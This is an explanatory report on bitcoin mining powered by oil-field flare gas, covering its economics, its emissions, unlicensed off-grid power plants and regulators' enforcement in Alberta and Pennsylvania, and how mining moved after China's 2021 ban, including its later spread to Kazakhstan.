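| Date in 2026 | Hashprice | Revenue per day | Left after grid power at 5 cents | Left after generator costs, with free gas |
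|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2 | $33.10 | $2,069 | $569 | $1,345 |
| November 29 | $25.93 | $1,621 | $121 | $897 |
| December 6 | $19.04 | $1,190 | –$310 | $466 |

Free gas saves the miner $776 a day on electricity in every row, whatever bitcoin is worth. In a good month the saving adds to profit, but in December 2026 the mine could not have run without it. The miner also can't afford to pay much for the gas. Every dollar per Mcf adds $300 a day in costs, so at December's revenue a price of about $1.55 per Mcf would use up the whole $466.

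Newer machines make grid power more competitive. Bitmain's S21 XP uses 13.5 joules per terahash, and a 1.25-megawatt installation would earn $1,763 a day at the December hashprice, enough to cover grid power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same capacity of older S19K Pros, which use 23 joules per terahash, would fall $465 a day short of covering grid power but could still cover the costs of a generator running on free gas.

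In 2021 Upstream's customers mostly used an even older machine, the S9, which cost about a fifteenth as much per kilowatt as a new one. The low price reduced the cost of leaving equipment at a well that might be an hour's drive from the nearest worker. The S9 uses roughly 100 joules per terahash, which was workable when revenue was high. Upstream reported revenue of more than $12 per Mcf from engines at one gas well near Lloydminster. At the December 2026 hashprice, S9s would bring in about 80 cents per Mcf, too little to cover engine maintenance.

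Even in 2021, Barbour's Canadian customers often bought mines more to keep selling oil than to earn bitcoin, because they had to shut down a well if they did nothing about its gas. Barbour estimated that an oil company would recover its outlay in about a year and a half, compared with 300 days to a year for a miner on the grid, who didn't need a generator.

### Crusoe's fleet and its 22 billion cubic feet

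Crusoe had 38 systems running in March 2021. That June, Cavness told Dietrich that the company expected to have about 100 within months, but in October Argus Media reported 44, with another 16 on the way. In August 2023, an agreement in Utah's Uinta Basin added capacity for 6 million cubic feet of gas a day, according to Crusoe (2023).

When Crusoe announced the sale of its mining business in March 2025, it said it had deployed more than 425 modular data centers in seven US states and Argentina, with over 250 megawatts of capacity in total. That is an average of about 0.6 megawatts each. In the same announcement, Crusoe said it had kept nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas from being flared since 2018 (Crusoe, 2025).

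The total looks small for a 250-megawatt fleet. At 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a fleet that size would use 60 million cubic feet of gas a day, or 22 billion a year, and Crusoe had been operating for almost seven years.

Most of the fleet was new, which explains part of the gap. Crusoe expected to be using almost 10 million cubic feet a day by the end of September 2021. But if use had risen steadily to 60 million by March 2025, the fleet would have burned about 44 billion cubic feet in those three and a half years, twice the total Crusoe gave for its whole history.

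Rich gas could account for some of the rest, because fewer cubic feet of it produce the same electricity. Crusoe's emissions example assumed gas with 1,500 Btu per cubic foot. With gas that rich, the full fleet would need 40 million cubic feet a day, but a fleet growing steadily to that size would still have used about 32 billion cubic feet.

Some of the 250 megawatts must therefore have arrived late, stood idle or run on something other than flare gas. Generators break down, wells decline, and containers do not run while they wait for a new site. Crusoe's count of modules deployed "to date" could also include some that it had already retired. An estimate of the company's electricity use based on its module count would probably have been far too high.

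### Does mining on waste gas cut emissions?

Burning gas in an engine produces carbon dioxide, just as a flare does. The climate benefit comes from burning methane that a flare would release unburned. Crusoe's *Minimizing harm of methane emissions through flare reduction* puts combustion at 99.9 percent in its engines, compared with an average of 91.1 percent for flares, and claims that its systems cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 68.6 percent.

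The arithmetic supports that figure only if methane's warming is measured over twenty years. Complete combustion of an Mcf of pure methane yields about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A flare that burns 91.1 percent of the methane produces 48 kilograms of carbon dioxide and releases 1.7 kilograms of methane. At methane's twenty-year warming factor of 82.5, the flare's emissions are equivalent to 189 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The engine's are equivalent to 54 kilograms, or 71 percent less. Over a hundred years, with the older factor of 25 that Barbour used, the reduction is 41 percent.

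It also depends on how well the flare was working:

| Share of gas the flare burns | Saving over 20 years | Saving over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 91.1% | 71% | 41% |
| 95% | 58% | 28% |
| 98% | 35% | 13% |

An average flare efficiency of 91.1 percent can include many flares that work well and a few that have gone out and release all their gas, so the benefit at one well is a poor guide to the benefit at the next. The benefit also depends on the engine. If it let 2 percent of the methane through instead of 0.1, the saving against the average flare would be 56 percent over twenty years. Upstream's staff disagreed about how flares compare with engines. Ortolf said that flares burn only 75 to 90 percent of their gas and engines burn all of it, while Barbour called the two "pretty equivalent" and said he had never found reliable figures for flares.

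Crusoe claims to have avoided a total of 2.7 million metric tons of emissions, which works out to 123 kilograms per Mcf. That is close to the 135 kilograms in the twenty-year calculation and more than three times the hundred-year result, so the company either used the twenty-year period or counted other avoided emissions, such as those from electricity it didn't draw from the grid.

Cavness made that second argument to Dietrich, saying that mining on flare gas replaced power use that would otherwise happen elsewhere. Bitcoin's design partly supports this. Since the number of new coins is nearly fixed, each new machine reduces everyone else's revenue and may push a less profitable miner out. But Ibañez and Freier argue that anyone who assigns emissions to mining should apply the same theory of cause and effect throughout. If Crusoe counts displaced grid power, it should also count any extra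 oil or gas that its mining makes possible.

Andrew Logan of Ceres, a clean-energy investor group, told Reuters that mining only moved emissions from one industry to another, and that bringing the gas to market would be better. A company that can dispose of its gas cheaply might drill more and put off building a pipeline.

Crusoe's early sales pitch gave critics good reason to think so. In January 2021 it described its objective as helping operators "maintain and increase oil production". It offered to let oil companies drill before pipelines were in place, and to let pipeline companies postpone spending until production justified it. By October, Crusoe no longer mentioned oil production in its stated objective, though it still offered to help companies drill before pipelines were in place.

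Bruce Larsen, the president of Kraken Oil & Gas, which owned the Sidney pad, told Dietrich that 90 percent of the company's revenue came from oil and that sites like Sidney didn't produce enough gas to justify a pipeline. Crusoe presented its equipment as a stopgap that could be removed once a pipeline was built.

Measured over twenty years, mining provides most of the climate benefit of a pipeline, and provides it sooner. Each thousand cubic feet (Mcf) of gas that goes to an engine instead of an average flare saves 135 kilograms of CO2-equivalent. A pipeline could save up to 189 kilograms, if its gas replaced gas that others would have produced and none of it leaked. Measured over a hundred years, mining provides less than half of the pipeline's benefit, and a long delay to the pipeline would do more harm than the mining did good.

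Larsen's point about revenue is weaker, because a mine can increase oil production even if it pays the oil company nothing. Where a regulator limits flaring, a producer needs another outlet for the gas before it can produce the oil. Barbour said the extra oil justified many of his Canadian projects, and Hart Energy's *Crusoe Energy Systems* notes that mining can save producers in the Uinta Basin from shutting down wells. Upstream also put mines on depleted gas wells in Pennsylvania and New York that could no longer supply the market at a profit. If those wells would otherwise have closed, the mines added emissions without replacing any flaring.

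In a rough calculation that assumes 2 Mcf of gas per barrel of oil, mining at a well that would have flared the gas anyway saves 270 kilograms of emissions per barrel over twenty years. At a well that would have shut down, mining adds about 540 kilograms per barrel, including 430 from burning the oil. The savings disappear if a third of the oil comes from wells that would have shut down, or about an eighth when emissions are measured over a hundred years. The true threshold is higher, because other producers would have supplied some of that oil. Crusoe's 2.7 million tons could be a fair estimate for pads like Sidney, where the gas was already burning, but the company didn't disclose in its announcement how many of its sites were like that.

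## Permits, incentives and unlicensed power plants in oil country, 2020 to 2025

A bitcoin mine on an oil field is also a small power station, and most of the rules that apply to it cover the exhaust and noise from its engines and who may run them. Many miners applied for the permits they needed, and some governments encouraged mining. Other miners started their generators without permits, and regulators in Alberta and Pennsylvania had to deal with plants that were already running.

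### Mines that officials welcomed

In 2021, North Dakota's legislature passed Senate Bill 2328, which created a tax credit for flare-mitigation systems. The credit probably made mines easier to find, because a producer who claims it has to tell the state that there is a system at the well.

In Colorado, regulators knew about the mining in the Jackson County oil field and welcomed it too, as an alternative to flaring.

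In Montana, Crusoe applied for an air permit for six engines of 2,500 horsepower each. The application was complete on September 27, 2024, and the permit became final on December 4, less than ten weeks later. Together the engines could deliver about 11 megawatts, more than any of the plants that Alberta had found running without approval in 2021 and 2022. The permit covered exhaust, not computing, but the file identified the power plant's location and operator.

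Alberta also approved large mines whose owners applied before building. In January 2023, the Alberta Utilities Commission allowed Pathfinder Energy to build a 60-megawatt power plant for bitcoin mining (*Rocky 5 Bitcoin Mining Power Plant*, 2023).

### Alberta's exemption for small private plants

Alberta law requires the commission's approval for almost any power plant in the province, including one with no grid connection. Between 2014 and April 2022, however, the owner of a plant of at least 1 but less than 10 megawatts could go ahead without an application if it met these conditions:

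- the owner generated the electricity solely for the owner's own use
- the plant did not "directly and adversely" affect anyone
- it stayed within the province's noise limits
- it had no adverse effect on the environment

According to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Regulatory streamlining of all new power plants* (2022), the commission had intended the exemption from a full application for temporary, emergency and mostly remote generators that were unlikely to bother anyone. A plant of the same size that fed the provincial grid did not qualify. Off-grid plants therefore received the least regulatory scrutiny, and no grid company would see them either.

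Bankes (2021), in *Off-Grid Energy for Bitcoin Mines in Alberta*, objected that the exemption left private owners to judge the public interest, which is the commission's job. A company judging whether its own generator harms the neighbors has a good reason to say no, and it may never have read the rule. The exemption made sense for a backup generator at a remote camp, where an application could cost more than any harm it prevented, but it suited mines badly because they run engines and fans day and night, all year.

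### Link Global's three plants

Link Global Technologies, a Vancouver company that later renamed itself Green Block Mining, started two plants in Alberta in the summer of 2020 without applying to the Alberta Utilities Commission. The larger plant, in Sturgeon County near Edmonton, began running on August 27. It had four gas generators with a combined capacity of 5 megawatts, according to the commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2022), a reissue of its August 2021 decision. The gas came from wells connected to the site. A small surplus flowed into a pipeline, so the gas wasn't stranded.

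The nearest house was about 510 meters from the plant, and the first row of homes in the community of Greystone Manor was about 685 meters away. Residents complained about the noise, and the commission's enforcement staff, who work independently of the commissioners, opened an investigation. Link Global hired an acoustics firm, which found that the plant had exceeded the night-time limit at one house on four nights, by at most 1.7 decibels. The company later stacked hay bales around the site, and a new survey found the noise within the limit. Doing this in August 2020 might have prevented the complaints, and without them the commission might never have heard of the plant.

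Link Global said it hadn't known the rules. It had not consulted its neighbors, studied the noise or assessed the environmental effects, and it lacked the separate environmental approval that Alberta requires for gas-fired plants above 1 megawatt. The enforcement staff accepted the company's explanation in a partial settlement that describes it as "unaware" of the requirements. Bankes said the word was "doing a lot of work". The commission also accepted the settlement but criticized the company for building several power plants in an unfamiliar province without checking the law.

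On March 19, 2021, the commission ordered Link Global to shut the plant down every night from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and to confirm by letter that it had done so. Link Global replied by email the next day that the generators would be shut off that night. On March 22, the enforcement staff passed on a neighbor's report that they were still running. The commission sent inspectors, who watched the shutdown on March 25, but the confirming letter didn't arrive until April 8.

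Link Global reasonably explained that it had delayed shutting down because the neighboring gas plant needed somewhere to send its gas. In the end, the gas plant also had to close every night. The commission accepted the explanation but found that the company had broken the order by failing to say what it was doing. If the power plant had been on the grid, the system operator could have checked its meter. Because it was not, the commission had to rely on what a neighbor heard and a site visit to find out whether the company was obeying the order.

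Link Global's other plant, near Kirkwall, started running on June 26, 2020, two months before the one in Sturgeon County. The 3.5-megawatt plant used the same type of generator, but the nearest house was two kilometers away and nobody complained. Sound in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the same equipment would have been about 12 decibels quieter at the house nearest the Kirkwall plant than at the one nearest the Sturgeon plant. Kirkwall wasn't part of the original investigation and came into the case only because Link Global and the enforcement staff agreed to include it in their settlement.

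The two sides disagreed about whether the plants had generated power for the owner's own use. When the plants started, Link Global owned the generators and sold the electricity to Block One, the company that owned the mining machines. Link Global argued that the two companies were partners in practice. Block One's founders held about 10 percent of Link Global's shares and sat on its board, and the mining rewards went into a bitcoin wallet that Link Global controlled.

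On March 8, 2021, four days before the enforcement staff filed their case, Block One sold the machines to Link Global. The commission ruled that the plants met the own-use test only after the sale, although nothing but the ownership of the machines had changed at either site.

Both plants passed that test, but the commission still ordered them to shut down on August 19, 2021. The Sturgeon plant might still affect its neighbors, who hadn't had a chance to state their concerns, and neither plant had environmental approval or proof that it didn't need any.

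### The third plant and the concealment charge

Link Global had meanwhile opened a third plant, in Westlock County. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022) says the plant started on March 10, 2021, two days after the sale of the machines and nine days before the commission's night-time order. The plant had six generators with a total capacity of 8.85 megawatts, more than the other two plants combined but still below the 10-megawatt limit.

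Link Global probably knew the rules by the time it started the Westlock plant, because enforcement staff were already investigating its Sturgeon plant and had asked when that plant began running. Westlock had been running for ten weeks when the two sides filed an agreed statement of facts about Sturgeon and Kirkwall in May 2021. It kept running after the August order closed the other two.

Investigators found the Westlock plant running and opened a second case about three weeks after that order, according to the Alberta newspaper Rocky Mountain Outlook. The commission did not explain in its decision how they found it. Link Global shut the plant on November 30, 2021, after the enforcement staff asked for an order to close it.

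The enforcement staff accused Link Global of running a plant at Westlock without approval and of concealing its actions in a way that impeded the commission's work. Because the company admitted the first violation, the staff considered the second less important. They proposed to drop concealment as a separate charge and raise it when the commission set the penalty. The commission agreed in May 2022, so Link Global settled the case without a separate finding on whether it had hidden Westlock, its largest plant, from the people investigating the other two.

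### From C$7 million to C$220,000

The partial settlement had set a fine of 50,000 to 75,000 Canadian dollars (C$) for the violations at Sturgeon and Kirkwall, with a reduction of up to half for admitting them. Much larger sums were at stake in "disgorgement", an order to hand over the gains from breaking the law. In September 2021 the enforcement staff asked for about C$2 million for the electricity from the two plants, more than C$5 million for the bitcoin and another C$81,000 in penalties, according to CoinGeek, a trade publication. The total of about C$7.1 million did not yet include Westlock.

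The staff needed the company's accounts to justify a figure like that. Link Global said in the summer of 2022 that its auditors had almost finished, then missed one deadline after another for more than a year. In October 2023 one of its directors, Kevin Ma, swore in an affidavit that the company had never mined bitcoin at any of its Alberta plants, alone or with anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with what the company told the commission in 2021, that it owned the machines and received the mining rewards.

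Ma's unaudited financial records showed a loss of more than C$30 million in 2021 and revenue of about C$520,100 from the power plants. If all three plants had run at full capacity, that revenue would be about half a Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour, even if it covered only 2021. Unless the records were incomplete, the plants must have run far below capacity or sold their power for almost nothing.

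The commission approved a final settlement on December 21, 2023, partly because a three-year legal deadline was approaching. It conceded that the C$7 million claim might have been based on an incomplete understanding of the company's business and profits. Link Global had to pay a penalty of C$346,500 and up to C$60,000 of the staff's legal costs, and it agreed never to operate in Alberta again.

The company struggled to pay even this penalty. In January 2024 it paid the legal costs and C$140,000 of the penalty, and said that it was insolvent and had to raise the money from investors, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023* (2024). In March, in a second decision under the same title, the commission refused to give it more time to pay the outstanding C$186,500. By then the company had paid C$220,000 in total,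 about 3 percent of what the staff had first sought.

After nearly three years, the regulator knew where and when the generators had run, but it still couldn't say with confidence who had earned the bitcoin. Mining equipment is easy to see on a site visit, but the income goes to a digital wallet, and investigators need records from a company that has good reason to delay in order to trace it.

### Avex, Energy Sustain and Mojek

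Alberta's other cases were smaller and also came to light because of noise. Avex Energy ran its 3.55-megawatt Red Willow plant in the County of Stettler from April 23 to December 22, 2021, and sold the power to bitcoin miners. Enforcement staff began investigating residents' complaints after the plant had run for more than seven months, and Avex closed it at their request within the month. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement with Avex Energy Inc* (2024) requires the company to pay C$241,477, all but C$10,496 of it disgorgement. Because Avex admitted the violation and cooperated, the commission let it keep part of its gains and pay in monthly installments over three years.

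Energy Sustain Service tried to follow the rules but misread them. In February 2022 it put a 1.475-megawatt generator at an oil and gas well in Brazeau County that had been shut since 2017, when its gas pipeline closed. The well's owner, Response Energy, used some of the electricity to recover oil, and the rest powered 87 mining machines. Before starting, the companies consulted residents within 500 meters and sent information to those within 1,500 meters. They believed the plant was small enough to need no approval, but the limit for that exemption was 1 megawatt.

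The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Energy Sustain Service Ltd. and Zong Tang, Phase 1* (2023) reports that neighbors learned from this consultation about a generator but not a bitcoin mine. They complained to the commission on March 8, three weeks after operations started. The enforcement staff assumed that Response Energy ran the plant and dealt with that company for more than four months. The staff first heard of Energy Sustain on July 20, seven weeks after the plant had closed at their request.

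The commission found that Energy Sustain had run the plant without approval, but did not find that it had broken the noise rules. It was unclear whether the noise came from the generator or the mining machines, according to CTV News' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin*. The company paid a C$10,000 fine in a 2024 settlement. It had already switched to a quieter 503-kilowatt generator, well below the 1-megawatt limit. That was probably still enough power, since 87 typical machines would need only about 300 kilowatts.

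Mojek Resources applied to build a 96-megawatt plant to power 64 containers of mining machines at an existing oil facility, but the Alberta Utilities Commission refused the application. The commission's *Gage Bitcoin Mine Power Plant* (2023) gives two grounds. Mojek had not properly consulted people living within 800 meters. Its application also named Mojek as the mine's owner, but its own consultant testified that a third party would own it. If a third party owned the mine, the law could require the mine to buy its power from the grid.

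At the hearing, the commission also learned that Mojek owed the local municipality taxes equal to 5 percent of the municipality's revenue, and that the province's energy regulator had taken over Mojek's assets after a long record of violations. Under the old exemption, Mojek could have tried to start ten smaller plants without approval, provided that each was on a separate site and met the other conditions. If it had succeeded, the commission would not have learned any of this at a hearing.

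### The end of the exemption

In March 2022 the commission announced that it would end the own-use exemption for plants of 1 to 10 megawatts on April 25. It had been getting many inquiries about the exemption and wanted to know how much generation of this size people were building, which it had had no routine way to track for eight years.

The change applied only to new plants. Anyone who had started under the exemption could carry on without registering, so the commission still had no complete list of plants. Owners of new plants had to fill in a checklist stating the plant's location and size and confirming that it met the noise, environmental and other conditions. They didn't need to submit evidence, and the commission promised an answer within five business days. With such a short wait, an operator had almost nothing to gain by starting without permission, unless it knew that the plant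 would fail to meet the conditions.

The Alberta Utilities Commission tightened its power plant checklist in June 2026, after an increase in new operators who might not know Alberta's rules. Applicants must now submit a list of the people they notified and a signed memo from an environmental professional, and confirm that the plant needs no noise-reduction measures. A plant that relies on hay bales to reduce noise would therefore need a full application. The *Revised power plant checklist application form* (2026) also doubles the promised review time to ten business days.

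Plants below 1 megawatt remain exempt from approval. An ordinary gas generator producing 1 megawatt burns about 240 Mcf of gas a day. A miner with several small wells could therefore build a large operation without ever applying to the commission, as long as each site stayed below the limit. The miner would lose some economies of scale and spend more on driving between wells.

### A Pennsylvania mine that came and went

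Diversified Energy, an Alabama company that buys aging gas wells, applied for permits but started operating without waiting for a decision. Its Longhorn Pad A is on public hunting land in Elk County, in northwestern Pennsylvania. Another company drilled the wells in 2011, and they sat idle for about a decade. In December 2022 Diversified started running generators on their gas to power a bitcoin mine, according to Capital & Main's *Fracking-powered crypto mine in Pennsylvania shuts down without word to regulators*.

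Pennsylvania issued the air permit in December 2023, after the mine had operated without one for about a year. During that time, residents complained about noise, and Diversified did not respond to state agencies' questions about its plans. The state's environmental regulator therefore knew that the site existed and had no permit when it approved the plant. The approval probably encouraged other operators to start before they had permits.

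On March 4, 2025, a state inspector visited the pad and found empty metal sheds. The generators and mining machines were gone, and Diversified had told neither the regulator nor the township. PJ Piccirillo, a township supervisor, believed the company had stopped running the site after the township limited noise and light from bitcoin mines in 2023. If that is right, the mine may have been idle for a year or more before the state noticed. But Capital & Main reported that the mine ran for a little over two years, which would put the closure shortly before the inspection.

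The regulator cited Diversified on March 10 for abandoning the wells and later gave it until September to plug them. The company replied that "technically the site isn't abandoned" and that it planned to produce gas there again. The state's game commission, which leases out the land, also declined to call the wells abandoned. The dispute matters because plugging a well can cost more than $100,000. The wells can leak methane for years after a miner removes its machines.

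Within days of the inspection, Diversified announced a partnership to supply off-grid data centers with power from natural gas and coal-mine gas.

### How the unlicensed sites came to light

The six sites ran without a required approval for between three and fourteen months:

| Site | Capacity | How regulators learned of it | Time without approval | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon (Link Global) | 5 MW | Noise complaint | 12 months | Share of C$346,500 |
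| Kirkwall (Link Global) | 3.5 MW | Settlement talks over Sturgeon | 14 months | Share of C$346,500 |
| Westlock (Link Global) | 8.85 MW | Second investigation of the company | 9 months | Share of C$346,500 |
| Red Willow (Avex) | 3.55 MW | Noise complaints | 8 months | C$241,477 |
| Brazeau County (Energy Sustain) | 1.475 MW | Noise complaint | 3.5 months | C$10,000 |
| Longhorn Pad A (Diversified) | Not reported | The company's permit application | About 12 months | No fine reported |

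Regulators took longest to act on the site with no close neighbors and acted fastest where residents complained within weeks. Energy Sustain's plant was also the smallest in Alberta's record, so a plant's size did not reliably predict how soon anyone would notice it. Once investigators had a complaint, they could usually get a plant closed within a few months. Most of the delay came before the complaint, or after the closure in settling who owed what.

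The penalties were small compared with what a mine could earn. If the plants ran at full capacity throughout, Avex's penalty for Red Willow came to about 1.2 Canadian cents (just under one US cent) per kilowatt-hour, and Energy Sustain and Link Global each owed about 0.3 Canadian cents. In 2021 Upstream Data reported mining revenue of more than $12 per Mcf at one Canadian well, which is at least 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A fine of about one cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly have deterred an operator. If the plants ran below capacity, the fine per kilowatt-hour was higher, but it would have had to be many times higher to be a deterrent.

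The same penalty takes a larger share of income when margins are thinner. At the hashprice of early December 2026, a mine using free gas would have about 1.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour left after paying for its generator, and a penalty like Avex's would take more than half of that. In good years, closure may be the greater threat, because a plant that has to stop for months while its owner applies for approval loses all its mining income, and its machines still lose value.

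These cases do not show how many unlicensed sites went undetected. Noise complaints led to the first investigation of each of the three Alberta companies, so the province's record mostly covers mines that people could hear. Such a record can miss a lot of capacity. Complaints exposed only one of Link Global's three plants, which had less than a third of their combined capacity. That ratio should not be applied to the rest of the province, because it comes from a single company that came to the regulator's attention through a site near houses.

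A lull in enforcement cannot prove that operators have started to comply. The Alberta Utilities Commission lists 29 enforcement decisions of all kinds between March 2021 and April 2026, but none between October 2024 and March 2026. By then new operators could get approval in days and mining was less profitable, so there may have been fewer unlicensed plants to find. Operators may also have bought quieter equipment or moved further from neighbors.

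## China's 2021 ban and where the machines went

In 2021 China's government set out to close an industry that used roughly 4,000 megawatts and did almost half of the world's bitcoin mining. Alberta's regulators, by comparison, spent almost three years on a few power plants of under 10 megawatts each. China's ban is the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether a state can remove computing from its territory. Its effects are also easier to check than those of most bans, because anyone can tell from the time between blocks how much mining has stopped, without relying on claims by officials or miners.

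### Region by region, May to September 2021

The central government's Financial Stability and Development Committee turned against Bitcoin mining in May 2021. *China is rationing hydropower* (Barrett, 2021) reports that Inner Mongolia was the first region to act. The national planning agency had criticized officials there for missing their carbon targets, and they shut the region's Bitcoin mines in May. Xinjiang and Yunnan followed in June.

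Miners in Sichuan thought their hydropower would protect them. But on June 18, local power companies received a planning memo with instructions to "filter out, clean up, and shut down" 26 suspected mining companies by June 20. Industry analysts estimated that more than 70 percent of China's mining capacity went offline in one week that month, as Mellor (2021) reported in *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions*. On September 15, the central bank and nine other bodies prohibited all cryptocurrency business in mainland China, according to Yang, Ge and colleagues.

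Sichuan enforced the ban through the mines' power suppliers. Its "model zones" probably made this easier, because the mines in them were already on the grid.

Officials also had less reason to protect miners than before, because the surplus hydropower was gone. Yunnan's hydropower supply in April 2021 was 11 percent lower than two years earlier, while demand for power had risen 30 percent that year. The province had eight aluminum smelters, up from three in 2019, and they used 18 percent of its power output. Guangdong, a manufacturing province that gets almost a third of its electricity from Yunnan's dams, was rationing power to factories.

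The shortage explains better than politics why provinces that had tried to attract miners for years closed the mines so quickly. Many people in the crypto business saw the ban as a political campaign against money Beijing couldn't control, and the finance committee's role supports that view.

### How much mining stopped

The network's hash rate fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10^18 guesses a second) on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

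A one-day low exaggerates the fall, because daily estimates are noisy and this was the lowest of many. Fortune (2021) provides a steadier figure, reporting at the start of September that the hash rate had risen by as much as 55 percent since early July. Cambridge's figures imply an average of about 137 EH/s in September, so the network was probably running at around 88 EH/s in early July. It had averaged about 170 EH/s before the Xinjiang blackout in April. That is a drop of 48 percent, close to China's measured share of 46 percent in April.

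China most likely stopped nearly all the mining on its territory within two months. Bitcoin's price roughly halved over the same months, which could have led miners in other countries to switch off too. But with so many Chinese machines gone, each remaining machine earned almost twice as many coins once the network had adjusted its difficulty, which offset most of the fall in price.

### Why the machines took months to move

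Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, argue that after one country bans mining, the network's hash rate should return to its old level unless the ban permanently lowers bitcoin's price. The ban raises miners' income everywhere else, which attracts new machines and the machines idled by the ban to places where mining is still legal.

The machines were easy to ship, and Chinese miners had trucked theirs between dams and coal plants every year, but always to sheds that already had power. In the summer of 2021 they needed a new power supply all at once. China's share of the network in April was about 78 EH/s, which would have drawn around 3,900 megawatts at the efficiency of the time. Crusoe took more than six years to build a fleet of 250 megawatts, about a sixteenth of that. Running all the Chinese machines on oil-field gas would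 have cost about $3 billion for the generators alone, at $1 million for each 1.25-megawatt generator. A site on the grid needs no generator, but it needs transformers and a utility willing to connect it.

Machines without a site went into storage, and six months there used up about a third of their 18-month working life. Shipping an older machine abroad and housing it there could easily cost more than the machine would ever earn. Some miners sold their machines second-hand and others sent them to countries such as Kazakhstan, according to an interview in The Information. In September, Danni Zheng, a vice president of the mining company BIT Mining, told Fortune only that Chinese miners might have begun restarting their machines overseas.

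The six-month recovery doesn't mean that all the Chinese machines had been installed elsewhere by December, because North American companies were also installing new ones. The executive interviewed by The Information planned to add 100,000 machines in a year. Their combined 10 EH/s would have replaced about an eighth of China's lost capacity.

Cambridge's estimates show where mining grew. The figures below are in EH/s, some of them worked out from the percentages that Cambridge published:

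| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Iran | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Other countries | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| World | 120.7 | 187.6 |

The United States' share of Bitcoin mining was already growing before the ban. It doubled from 10.6 to 21.8 percent in the first half of 2021, then reached 35.4 percent in August and 37.8 percent by January 2022. More than half of American mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where Cambridge suggests that miners found cheap electricity, space in existing facilities and favorable laws. Georgia had 31 percent of American mining but has no significant oil fields. Most of the American growth probably went to sites on the grid, because miners could plug in thousands of machines soonest there.

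### The mining that reappeared in China

The table's largest increase is in China, where mining was illegal. Cambridge recorded almost no mining there in July and August 2021. In September it recorded 30.5 EH/s, or 22.3 percent of the network, and in January 2022 China still had 21.1 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for Kazakhstan.

Cambridge concluded that a large covert industry had formed, and named off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways miners hid. But its researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought many had kept mining covertly after the ban and routed their traffic through servers abroad, which kept them off Cambridge's map of China, then switched to relay servers inside China once they felt safer. These servers still hid the miners' sites but showed that they were in China. The South China Morning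 Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* gave the same explanation.

Between August and September, the network grew by 16 EH/s while recorded mining in China grew by 30.5 EH/s, so recorded mining in all other countries must have fallen by 14.5 EH/s. A real fall of that size is hard to believe, because mining was unusually profitable at the time and Kazakhstan's hash rate was still rising. At least half of China's recorded growth in September therefore probably came from machines that were already running there in August under foreign addresses. Some of them may have been recorded in Russia, since Russia's figure later dropped by more than a third, which puzzled the Cambridge team.

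Most of the covert miners must have shut down in June and started again within weeks. A relay server can hide where a machine is, but the global hash rate still falls when the machine is turned off. The network was at 88 EH/s in early July, and capacity outside China had been about 92 EH/s before the ban, which leaves little room for Chinese machines to have run without a break. The estimates are rough enough that perhaps a tenth of those machines could have done so.

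The evidence that miners used off-grid power is weaker. Cambridge cited a CNBC report for this, and internet addresses don't indicate whether a mine is on the grid. At the efficiency of the time, China's 39.6 EH/s in January 2022 needed about 2,000 megawatts, equivalent to 2,000 one-megawatt sites or 80 hydropower stations the size of the one where HaoBTC built its mine.

Small hydropower stations can't easily account for all the mining recorded in China after the ban. The country's recorded hash rate rose by 9 EH/s between September and January, as rivers were falling and dam owners were raising their prices. Some miners could afford those prices when bitcoin was expensive, but others were probably using coal power or the ordinary grid, perhaps through a factory's account.

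### Kazakhstan's boom and shortage

Kazakhstan was close, had cheap coal power and welcomed miners at first. On June 25, 2021, days after the shutdown in Sichuan, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a law that formally legalized mining. According to VATupdate (2021), the law also charged miners one tenge, about a quarter of a US cent, per kilowatt-hour from January 2022.

Kazakhstan's share of the network more than doubled, from 8.2 percent in April to 18.1 percent in August, and its hash rate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October. Mining at that rate would have drawn close to 1,400 megawatts, more than the grid could support. Repeated power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022 forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue miners who hadn't registered.

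Kazakhstan added restrictions over the following years. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) lists electricity rationing, a crackdown on illegal operators and a rule that made miners sell their coins through Astana's financial center. The government later dropped the compulsory sales, according to AMBCrypto's *Crypto miners rejoice*. By June 2026 Kazakhstan was down to 15 EH/s and had fallen out of the top ten mining countries for the first time in years. Modern machines would need about 300 megawatts to produce that hashrate, less than a quarter of what the country's mines used at their peak.

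In July 2026 Kazakhstan's government tried to win miners back with a decree, signed by Tokayev, that lets oil producers use flare gas to generate off-grid power for mining, as Interfax-Kazakhstan reported in *Kazakhstan to power crypto mining with flare gas from oil fields* (2026). Other natural gas from the fields may also qualify, but only where the state doesn't need it, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *President Signs Decree "On Measures to Stimulate and Develop the Digital Assets*. The authorities want miners to generate their own power so that they don't burden the grid, according to Zhdanov in *Miners, DeFi and Digital Bonds*. They also want to reduce flaring and produce more oil, according to Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (2026). The extra oil could cancel the climate benefit of less flaring.

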